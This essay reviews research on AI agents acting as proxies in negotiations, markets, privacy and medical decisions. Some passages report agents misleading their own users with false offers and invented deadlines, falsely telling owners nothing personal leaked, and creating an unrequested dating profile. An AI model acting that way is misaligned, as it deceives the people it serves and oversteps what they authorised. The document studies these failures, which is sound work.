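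4. When nobody has anywhere left to apply, the provisional matches become final.

If everyone ranks honestly, the result is a stable matching, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The side that applies can't gain by lying about its preferences.

With deferred acceptance, the agents reached a stable result at least 86% of the time in every condition. When they negotiated with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, the rate never exceeded 60%. When they chose whom to talk to, it was usually below 70% but close to 100% in a few conditions.

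Hoshino and colleagues also compared how often agents submitted their true ranking with results from earlier experiments on people:

| Algorithm | Can an applicant gain by lying? | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

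The second algorithm gives up some stability to get applicants places they like more. In the third, applicants take turns choosing in a random order. The comparison with people is looser for the third algorithm because the instructions were different.

The agents weren't honest in general. The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final at once, so an applicant who fails to get a popular first choice may find their second choice already taken. Applicants can therefore do better by ranking a safer option first. The agents often did this, and often got a better match as a result. They knew everyone else's preferences, which made such tactics easier than they would be in most real markets. GPT-5.2 lied more often when the same problem was described as being about jobs than when it was described as being about schools or nurseries.

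"Truthful" here means that the agent submitted the list in its prompt. If a service guessed Ruth's list from her card and put the radio lover first, deferred acceptance would match her using the wrong list. Ruth could write the ranking herself, which would take less effort than negotiating with every candidate. But a ranking can't produce a new arrangement, such as playing the radio only on weekdays, so some people would still want to negotiate.

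### The case for representative agents

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, expects millions of AI agents to act for people in work, commerce and democracy. A small misunderstanding of what someone wants could then grow as agents respond to each other's output, too quickly for people to correct it by giving feedback afterwards. The organisation therefore argues that people will need representative agents that model their preferences, goals and values, and continually check whether other agents are acting in their interests.

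CIP's main example is a law to phase out petrol vehicles. Each citizen's agent would receive a forecast of what the law would cost that citizen's family and how it would affect local air quality and health. Legislators could then see the conditions under which people would accept the law, which an ordinary poll wouldn't show. CIP thinks this would make "latent preferences legible" to citizens as well as to the system.

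The budget study supports part of this case. The agents moved group decisions towards what their simulated owners wanted, and real participants rated the process about as fair as taking part themselves. If people mainly lack time, as Hidalgo argued, a moderately good representative could be better than none. Participants were excited about contributing to more policies than they otherwise could, although 80% were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the process.

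The evidence on drift also applies to a representative meant to keep other agents on course, since it is a language model too and can move away from its owner's views in a long exchange. If legislators learned that Ruth's agent would accept the law in return for a £500 grant, they would also need to know whether the figure came from Ruth or from her agent's tendency to cooperate. It would help to keep the interview as a fixed record and to show which positions Ruth stated and which her agent reached during the discussion.

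CIP recognises that an inaccurate representative is useless. It proposes a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent passes if its owner can't distinguish its choices from their own. It also says that agents need a way to decide when to ask their owner, and that testing should continue while they are in use. But an agent could pass the test by making convincing choices one at a time and still give way in an argument where its owner wouldn't.

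CIP also plans to test whether models can predict how people's poll answers change after deliberation. This is closer to what is needed, but the plan covers demographic groups, not individuals.

Anthis and colleagues' set-up could test individuals, because the other four participants in direct discussion are already AI agents. After an interview, a person would join one discussion while their proxy joined another with the same four agents and the same topic. Researchers would then compare the person's final budget with their proxy's. The baseline would be a proxy that ignores every argument and repeats the preferences its owner stated in the interview.

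## Do people notice when their proxy serves them badly?

The easiest way to check a proxy is to ask the person it represents. People in the budget study generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and a flatmate service could ask Ruth the same question after every viewing. But her answer is useful only if she would notice when her proxy had served her badly. An experiment with real goods and a small study on household energy both suggest that she often wouldn't.

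### A market run by proxies

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic held a market for employees in its San Francisco office, with its Claude models doing all the buying and selling (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each of 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each volunteer's answers went into their agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting their owners.

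The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was an all-Opus one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Before the employees met to exchange the goods, they answered a survey about their results in all four markets, without knowing which one was real or how the markets differed.

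| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 more |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher, possibly by chance |
| Perceived fairness of a deal (1 to 7) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the differences are roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the averages may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

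### What the owners noticed

The fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. On that scale, 1 meant unfair to one party, 4 meant fair, and 7 meant unfair to the other party. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, someone whose agent sold at high prices and bought at low ones could rate some deals near 7 and others near 1, and still average about 4. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and they showed no clear difference either.

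The survey also asked people to rank their four sets of results. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. But the sample is too small to show that people noticed nothing. Even if 70% of people preferred their Opus results, a group of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about half the time.

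The participants could compare four sets of results, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one. But they had little to lose. People in the real market took part in 5.4 deals on average, so losing about $2.50 on each would cost them about $14 in total, and they may have cared more about what they bought than about the price.

Telling an agent how to bargain didn't make up for a weaker model. Some participants asked for hard bargaining, and others wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, the difference was about $1 and could be due to chance. People chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test. In the budget discussions,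 researchers randomly made some agents less cooperative, and those agents did gain influence.

Owners can easily see whether an agent follows instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it tipped its hat and wiped away tears while it haggled. He could tell from this that the agent had followed his instructions, but not whether it had got him a good price.

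Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had matched his taste but missed that he didn't need another snowboard. People decide what to pay for based on what they already own as well as what they like. Similarly, Ruth's proxy might correctly learn that she likes living with someone who cooks, but keep looking for a cook after a friend who cooks has agreed to move in. The owner of two snowboards will notice the mistake, but the seller who gets $38 for a bike may never find out that it could have sold for $65.

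### Approving a deal on the proxy's word

An obvious remedy is to have owners approve each deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, examined this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, for example over the price of a car or the terms of an engineer's contract. In some, a language model played the user, and the agent could consult this user and needed their consent to close a deal. The user could read the agent's private messages to them, but not the messages between the two agents.

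Adding a user to one side raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. The gain seems to have come from what users told their agents, because it disappeared when they only gave approval in stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain was 7.0% when users took full part in the opening consultation but gave stock replies after that.

In 14.3% of games, agents also misled their own user or put unjustified pressure on them. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour didn't correlate with the payout, so a good result doesn't show that the agent's report was accurate. A separate language model identified these cases from the transcripts. The users were also simulated, and real users might question their agents more. Still, if Ruth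 can't see the negotiation, she has to rely on her proxy's description when deciding whether to approve the deal.

People might even approve a false account of their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better reply from pairs of chatbot replies and explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then after the swap praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

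The participants probably cared little about the replies, and they couldn't see the two replies side by side when they explained their choice. Some may have noticed something odd without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. People notice more often when the subject matters to them. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed 33% to 50% of reversals in their own moral and political answers, compared with 13% of swaps between photographs of faces. In related work, reversing people's political answers also shifted how they intended to vote. If Ruth's proxy wrongly reports that she preferred the second candidate, she may find reasons to agree and may continue to prefer him.

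### Helping to write the proxy

Owners might be better judges if they helped build their proxies. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, asked 12 people in the UK to help write agents that could make decisions about energy in their homes. Each person first filled in a questionnaire about their values, personality and home. GPT-5 turned the answers into a persona card, which the person then corrected and added to in an interview of up to an hour. One woman, for example, wanted her agent to take into account that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows.

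Participants then answered two or three test questions. One asked whether suppliers should be allowed to cut bills by a third for households that accept a limit on their power on winter evenings. Participants also read their agent's answer to each question, and if it was far from their own, the model used their comments to revise the card. If there was time, the agent then tried again.

Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. In the same survey, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They gave these ratings without seeing their agents' answers to the new questions.

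The agents' answers matched their owners' less well than the ratings suggest. Some agents took the same side as their owner every time, while others took the opposite side almost every time. An agent and its owner held strong opposing views only once, but milder disagreements were common. People sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", but agents never did, and agents expressed strong views more often. The agents were also more like one another than the people were. In the interviews, every agent supported a discounted energy tariff for people on benefits, while some of the participants opposed one. Agents mostly appealed to principles such as choice and transparency, whereas people talked about their families and daily routines.

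The agents showed the clearest slant on a proposal to charge all electric cars 25% more slowly during long periods of low renewable generation. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the owner opposed it. The owners worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits for the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents had to rely on general information.

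### How taking part can create trust

Fell argues that helping to write an agent can make people trust it too much, and calls this process an "overtrust engine". One reason is that a bad answer led to a revision, so most of the tests ended well. A few tests can also easily miss a proxy's mistakes. A proxy that misjudges one decision in five will still get three in a row right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

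Another possible reason is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague statements, such as those in a horoscope, as descriptions of themselves in particular. Each participant saw only their own agent, so nobody could tell that it gave much the same answers as everyone else's. Participants had also just helped to personalise their agents, which may have made the answers seem even more personal, and people tend to value things they helped to make.

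The agents' answers could also be flattering. One participant thought that prices that vary through the day would discourage people on a discounted tariff from sitting and watching television. The agent instead pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they use power. The participant then said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". In this case, they agreed because the participant moved towards the agent's view.

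That can also be useful. Another participant objected to automated control of his appliances until he read his agent's answer and realised he only objected to somebody else controlling them. He seems to have clarified a view he already held, whereas the first participant may have just preferred a kinder answer, and a satisfaction rating can't distinguish between these cases.

Twelve people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't help write their agents, so it can't show that helping made participants trust theirs. People's answers on unfamiliar subjects can shift, so Fell doesn't treat the survey as a fixed record of what they want. But random changes of mind wouldn't explain why the agents never chose "neither", or why they took the same side in every disagreement about car charging.

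### Is satisfaction what matters?

A proxy's misjudgments may not matter if its owner is happy. Fell writes that a proxy meant to act for its owner, not imitate them, succeeds if the owner feels well served. If Ruth lives happily with the flatmate her proxy chose, for example, she would have little reason to complain that it had misjudged her views on breakfast radio. Many of the volunteers in the office market enjoyed it, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like theirs. But they had volunteered to test their own employer's product, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

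This reply is convincing when the owner experiences the result herself and her experience is what counts, but less so when she is satisfied only because she doesn't know something. The person who sold the bike for $38 may have been content with the price, but would surely have preferred $65 from the same buyer. If the seller learned about the higher price and became dissatisfied, it wouldn't be because their preferences had changed.

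Missed opportunities are even harder to notice. People represented by Haiku made about two fewer deals each, and in an ordinary market they wouldn't know which deals they had missed. If Ruth's proxy rejects the candidate she would have liked best and shows her five others, she can be pleased with all five without knowing she missed a better one.

Some losses appear only when many proxies act at once. Suppose 100 people send their proxies to vote on the car-charging rule, and 60 of the owners oppose it. If 15 of those 60 have proxies that vote for it, and every other proxy votes as its owner would, the rule passes by 55 votes to 45 even though most of the group opposes it. Eighty-five owners would have no complaint about how their own proxy voted.

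People can also undervalue a proxy that serves them well. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In each game they could use a different kind of help from the same AI model. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a Delegate played for them. Only 19% of players liked the Delegate best, compared with 44% for the Advisor, but groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the Delegate. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often changed or ignored good suggestions.

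A company that relied on these preferences would promote the Advisor and might drop the Delegate, but the players weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the Advisor. They may have valued making their own decisions, and the evidence that delegating increased a player's own gains was only suggestive. Some of the benefit went to players who weren't using the AI, who gained 21.6% more when others delegated. The game fixed what each chip was worth to each player, so the Delegate, unlike Ruth's proxy, didn't have to guess what anyone wanted.

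### Asking the owner to answer first

Ruth's judgement would be a better check if she gave her own answer before seeing her proxy's. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, did this with 88 paid online survey takers. A GPT-4o twin of each person used their background and earlier answers to predict their answers to 43 new questions. Whenever the twin gave its answer a probability above 75%, the person answered the question before seeing the twin's answer.

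These confident answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.22 across all 43 questions. About 61% of participants said the twin often agreed with them, but only 5.7% trusted it fully and 25% didn't trust it at all. Participants were much more cautious than the people who helped write their energy agents, but the two studies differed in too many ways to show that answering first was the reason. Chan and colleagues didn't compare the twins with the item mean.

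The service could show Ruth ten candidates chosen at random from all those her proxy considered, including the ones it rejected. Before seeing the proxy's decisions, she would say which candidates she wanted to meet. If the proxy misjudges one candidate in five, there is an 89% chance that the ten will include at least one mistake. If it misjudges one in 50, the chance falls to 18%, so a small sample would usually miss rare errors. The sample also wouldn't show whether her proxy had settled for too little rent. To check, the service could have a second model negotiate for her in a parallel market, as Anthropic did, or compare her rent with the rent for similar rooms.

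## What can others learn about a person from their proxy's conversations?

Ruth's proxy needs her deadline for filling the room to judge which offers to accept. She can tell it never to mention the date to candidates, but a candidate's proxy might still infer that she is in a hurry from the way her proxy negotiates.

### Estimating a shopper's limit

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a shopping agent gives away about the most its owner would pay. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent discussed wireless headphones for up to four turns. A third model then estimated the buyer's limit from the transcript alone. The buyer's agent had one of two kinds of instruction:

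- A secret budget. The prompt gave a maximum in dollars and told the agent to keep it strictly confidential.
- A description. The prompt described a person, such as a graduate student or an audiophile, with no dollar figure.

Each kind covered six limits from $50 to $500, with 60 conversations at each limit, for a total of 720 across both kinds. For the descriptions, the researchers decided in advance how much each person would pay.

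| Buyer's limit | Average estimate, secret budget | Average estimate, description |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $111 | $88 |
| $100 | $155 | $104 |
| $150 | $185 | $163 |
| $200 | $185 | $260 |
| $300 | $211 | $377 |
| $500 | $222 | $510 |

When the agents had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in the limit (95% interval 17 to 26 cents). When they had a description of the person, it rose by a dollar (interval 96 cents to $1.05). The agents kept the secret number fairly well, but they shopped like the person in the description, which Alavi and Nozari call "role coherence". They point out that the agent is only doing what its owner asked. When they deleted every clue to the buyer's identity from the transcripts, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. When they rewrote the descriptions without any words about money and ran new conversations, it rose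 by 85 cents.

These results don't show that a seller could estimate a real person's limit this accurately. No real student or audiophile said what they would pay, and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader. The reader mostly recovered what the researchers expected a certain type of person to spend. Even that depended on the description. Three descriptions meant to suggest a limit of $300 led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The reader would probably underestimate the limit of a student who has saved up for good headphones. The study also didn't test an agent that has both a description and a secret limit, as Ruth's proxy would.

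### What a leaked limit costs

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $200 for a pair of headphones and the seller would accept $120. Any price in between leaves both better off, with $80 of gain to divide. At $160, each gains $40. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, it can ask for $199, and a buyer with no better offer still gains $1 by accepting. If the seller overestimates the limit and insists on $260, there is no sale and each misses out on the $40 they could have gained.

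Whether a seller's agent can use the information depends partly on who makes the offers. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of agents bargain over a price. In one condition, both agents were told only whether a worthwhile deal existed, and in another they were told each other's exact limits. When the seller could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, exact limits raised the average share of the gain that GPT-5.1 sellers got from 69% to 97%. In the headphones example, that would raise the price from $175 to $198. Shops that set a price and don't haggle are in this position. With up to six messages, sellers who went first got 75%, or a price of $180. When the buyer made the only offer, exact limits cut the seller's share from 27% to almost nothing.

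In a different game, knowing the buyer's limit didn't help the seller. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents haggled over groceries for up to six rounds, with both sides naming a price at the same time. Scaled to the headphones example, average prices across five models ranged from $158 to $168 when neither side knew the other's limit, but fell to between $143 and $153 when only the seller knew both limits. In theory, this knowledge should raise prices, but the informed sellers lowered theirs towards the offers of buyers who didn't know how low the seller could go.

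However, the researchers also trained a small model to maximise the seller's profit when it knew the buyer's limit. Compared with the untrained model, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. That would be $28 or $38 on the headphones. With the more effective method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money by agreeing. Training also made the sellers less honest. Ordinary chatbots may not exploit what they learn about a buyer, but shops have a good reason to use agents trained to do so.

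### Leaks between helpful agents

Agents also give away private facts when nobody is trying to extract them. Wang and Jiang (2026) built AgentSocialBench, 352 invented scenarios in which agents coordinate plans for their owners. Facts in the owners' profiles are labelled by sensitivity, from 1 (public) to 5 (highly sensitive). An agent that handles one part of an owner's life, such as health, should not repeat facts labelled 3 or higher word for word to an agent that handles another part.

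The table gives the range across eight models when the agents had no privacy guidance. A judge, also a language model, counted hints as well as explicit statements.

| Category | Example | Private facts leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain | An owner's health agent helps her social agent plan a hike without revealing her chemotherapy | 40–67% |
| Mediated communication | An agent plans a dinner with a friend of its owner and hides the owner's tight budget | 21–30% |
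| Cross-user | Two owners' agents arrange joint workouts without revealing a heart condition | 14–29% |
| Group chat | A family's agents plan a party without revealing that one member has lost his job | 16–30% |
| Hub-and-spoke | A coordinator collects job candidates' salary expectations without passing them on to the other candidates | 6–20% (of pairs of participants) |
| Competitive | Agents compete to get their owners the same job | 8–10% |
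| Affinity-modulated | An agent may tell its owner's sister about her diabetes, but not an acquaintance | Agents followed the rules 99–100% of the time |

Leakage was highest between agents that serve the same owner. Wang and Jiang think this is because the task often involves the private fact, as when an illness determines how far someone can walk. Agents disclosed less when they were competing. Ruth's proxy might therefore reveal more in a friendly chat about sharing a flat than when openly competing for a room.

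Wang and Jiang conclude that privacy is harder to protect in these networks than when an agent works alone. One reason to expect this is that when several people are involved, an agent has to check each fact against what each of them is allowed to know. Another is that, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers mostly train models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't learn to keep track of who is allowed to know what.

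But AgentSocialBench doesn't test a single agent on the same tasks. The closest category is mediated communication, where one agent talks to a person, and all eight models leaked more there than when two owners' agents talked. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents working alone with their owners' apps, such as email and calendars, and 12 of them leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. The two studies' tasks differ too much to compare the leak rates directly, so the extra risk from coordinating across users remains unmeasured.

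### Privacy instructions that backfire

Telling agents to protect their owners' privacy had mixed results. Wang and Jiang's fullest instructions listed what an agent must not share, gave it vaguer phrases to use instead, and added a checklist for it to follow before each message. This worked well against explicit disclosures, with agents only hinting at or omitting 77–93% of the facts they had previously stated outright.

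However, agents now hinted at 10–20% of the facts they had not mentioned before. An agent that would have said nothing about its owner's health might now say that she "has some health considerations". Leakage between one owner's agents fell overall, but it rose in mediated and cross-user conversations, where agents had already been more discreet. Wang and Jiang call this the "abstraction paradox". The judge wasn't told which instructions the agents had, so it wasn't simply looking for the approved phrases.

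If Ruth's proxy were allowed to say that she "enjoys company at home", it might volunteer this to a candidate who would never have wondered whether she was lonely. Wang and Jiang suggest that when an agent has no need to raise a subject, telling it to avoid the subject altogether may work better.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general instruction, to share personal information only where it suits the context. In six-turn conversations, the instruction cut the share of inappropriate details that a small Qwen model leaked from 4.9% to 2.8%. It made much less difference to a larger Qwen model and none to a small Llama model. Without the instruction, the small Qwen model leaked three times as much in six turns as in one, while the larger Qwen model leaked about the same amount in both.

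Owners can't rely on their agents to report leaks either. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, whose choices can reveal facts about their owners. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told its owner that it had disclosed nothing personal.

### What the other side needs to know

A proxy that discloses nothing isn't much use. If Ruth's proxy never mentions the radio, a candidate who plays one every morning can't rule himself out. Sharma and colleagues also measured how often agents shared the details a task required. The small Llama model leaked less than 1% of the inappropriate details but shared only about a quarter of the necessary ones. The small Qwen model leaked 4% and shared about 40%. None of the seven models they tested combined high sharing with low leakage.

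Whether more detail helps depends on the agents and the problem. In another experiment, Erdogan and colleagues had two agents trade goods that they valued differently. Some agents learned only how the other side ranked the goods, while others learned its exact values. With exact values rather than rankings, Claude Sonnet 5's total gains rose from 72% to 86% of the maximum, but GPT-6 Sol's fell from 98% to 91%. GPT-6 Sol more often used the exact values to demand a larger share, which reduced the total.

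Those markets had only two kinds of goods. With ten kinds, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, because good trades were harder to find. Two people who differ only over rent and noise may only need to exchange a ranking ("quiet matters more to me than rent"). If they must also agree on guests, pets and chores, they may need to disclose more to find an arrangement that suits both.

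### Comparing the remedies

The most direct protection is to give the proxy less data. Information that never reaches Ruth's proxy can't leak from its conversations. *AirGapAgent* (2024) does this with two models. One reads all the owner's data and selects what the task needs. The other talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. Outsiders can't send messages to the first model, so tricking the second gets them only the selected data. If the second model needs more data, it can ask the owner.

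A buyer with a limit of $200 could apply this by telling their agent to go no higher than $160 without asking. The seller could then extract at most the $160 figure from the agent, though the buyer would have to answer more questions or miss some deals. Deciding in advance which personal details an agent needs is harder, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of limiting an agent's data. Telling others that Ruth works nights would explain why she wants quiet mornings, but it could also help a burglar.

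Another option is to give the proxy qualitative instructions instead of figures. Rankings worked well in the simpler swaps, but words aren't always safer than numbers. In the shopping experiment, agents with a secret budget revealed much less than those with a description. However, the agents with a budget had no information about the person, and Alavi and Nozari didn't measure whether the headphones these agents chose would have suited anyone.

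Alavi and Nozari argue that no prompt can stop a description from leaking, but they didn't test a prompt that tells the agent to shop like an average customer, so their claim isn't settled. They propose having an intermediary rewrite the description as a generic request, varying the description between sessions, or pooling many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to one person. They haven't tested these proposals either.

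A trusted intermediary can use exact preferences without passing them on. In deferred acceptance, for example, the algorithm uses Ruth's ranking but the candidates never see it. Erdogan and colleagues tested a more flexible version with four models. A third copy of the model, acting as mediator, proposed a swap that each side's agent could only accept or refuse. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, total gains were close to the maximum. When the two agents negotiated directly, they did better with rankings than with exact values. But if the mediator had only rankings or less, direct negotiation produced better results, because the agents could learn from each other's offers. Keeping the values private wasn't the only reason for the mediator's success, because it also aimed to maximise the total gain, which can be large even when one side gets little.

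*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes intermediaries that ask each side a series of questions and don't need all its preferences in advance. With secret sharing, no single intermediary has to see the answers. In a simplified version, a buyer's agent could split the buyer's $200 limit into two numbers that add up to it, such as 731 and −531, and send one to each of two servers. Neither number alone reveals the limit, but the servers can use both in joint calculations. *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) describes a system of this kind in which the servers could recover all the private information if they colluded.

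Even an honest intermediary can't remove the incentive to lie about a price. Suppose a program takes the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept, then sets the price halfway between them. If the true limits are $200 and $120, the price is $160, but a buyer who reports $150 pays only $135. If the seller also exaggerates and reports $155, the program finds no possible deal, and they lose the $80 they could have shared. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a classic theorem showing that when each side's limit is private, no voluntary system in which honesty is the best policy can, in general, guarantee every worthwhile deal.

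The price can also reveal a person's limit. If both sides report their limits honestly and the program sets the price halfway between them, a seller with a limit of $120 who sees a price of $160 can work out that the buyer's limit was $200. The seller learns this too late to affect this sale, but will know it the next time the buyer comes back.

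## When may an inferred preference be acted on?

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an AI agent with a tool called OpenClaw to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their owners, and was screening potential dates for him. The news agency AFP reported this in February 2026 in *When machines do the flirting*, published in The Straits Times.

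Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, so the agent was right about that. But he hadn't asked for a dating profile, and he said this one "doesn't really show who I actually am". An accurate inference about someone doesn't by itself give anybody permission to act on it, so even a perfect description of Luo wouldn't have entitled his agent to publish it. His instructions make the case less clear, because "other platforms" could include a dating site, though he didn't expect one.

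AFP also found a popular profile, "June Wu", that used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong has no AI agent, doesn't use dating apps and never gave her consent. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, thinks a person probably linked an agent to a fake account that used her photos, so the agent may not have misbehaved on its own. But the case still shows a limit on what owners can authorise. Ruth can let her proxy publish her own photo but not her former flatmate's, however well it understands what Ruth wants.

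People can also be allowed to decide for someone whose wishes they misjudge. Hospitals let relatives decide for unconscious patients, even though relatives often guess wrong about what the patient would choose. For almost 20 years, medical ethicists have discussed whether a program that guesses better should influence these decisions, and their arguments apply to AI proxies too.

### Deciding for patients who can't answer

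When patients can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a relative or friend, known as a surrogate. In countries that put great weight on individual choice, the surrogate should choose what the patient would choose if able, a standard called "substituted judgment".

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

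For a yes-or-no decision, 68% accuracy is better than tossing a coin, but a stranger who always predicted the most common choice might do as well. Surrogates keep their authority however well they predict, because the law or the patient gives it to them.

The idea of using a program to predict what treatment a patient would want goes back to 2007, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, and Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014. They suggested asking a large number of people what treatment they would want in various situations, then using characteristics such as age and religion to predict a particular patient's preferences. Critics objected that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what similar people tend to prefer.

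Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4 to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A language model fine-tuned on S's own emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers might predict that she would want it, even if most women her age would not. The model would also estimate how strongly she felt and how much say she would want her family to have.

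The main argument for the P4 is that the alternatives are poor. Surrogates are often wrong about what patients want, many find the responsibility distressing, and some patients have nobody to speak for them. Earp and colleagues therefore think the P4 would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know patients' wishes.

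Earp and colleagues say that patients would ideally agree in advance to the use of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) and choose which data it could draw on. Where the law gives relatives authority, the relatives would decide what role the P4 plays. Earp and colleagues don't conclude that the program itself should decide. If the patient never agreed to its use, doctors could ask a surrogate for consent, use only public information, go ahead anyway or not use the P4 at all. The paper takes no position on which of these is right.

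### How well the predictors work

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues write that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test so far. It used survey data on 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version of the model used only demographics, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their own partners did, with accuracy reaching 70.6%.

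That is an achievement, but the method still makes the wrong prediction for about three people in ten on a matter of life and death. It also learned from survey answers, whereas the P4 would learn from a person's own writing, so the result doesn't show that a P4 would work.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure from Singapore. In the study, 15 people aged 40 and over each trained an agent that could one day speak for them. They told it what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and said whether they would want resuscitation. Afterward, they saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed.

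Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. The agent matched their original choices only 56 times, or 75%. Always giving the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 times, although that figure is slightly inflated because the most common answers come from the same 15 people.

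The nine changes of mind may have been improvements, since the agent's reasons could have reminded people of something they cared about. They may instead have been misplaced approval of the kind that owners give their proxies in other settings. Either way, the 86.7% figure measures how acceptable people found the recommendations after reading the arguments for them, and a patient who has lost capacity can't read and judge those arguments. The National University of Singapore, where researchers are developing a P4, reports the figure on its project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, without mentioning the changes of mind.

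Two studies of decisions about kidneys give conflicting evidence on whether language models can learn from a person's earlier choices. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two possible transplants and asked it to predict another. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one choice and 80.0% after seeing five. However, the 605 patients were synthetic, and their choices were generated by a statistical model based on real patients' answers, which probably made them more regular than real people's choices.

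*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) instead asked language models to predict people's moral judgements about who should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions improved their predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of the person's other choices correctly, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. So the examples contained enough information about the individual, but the language models used it poorly, much as the twins did with their owners' survey records.

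### Is a correct prediction enough?

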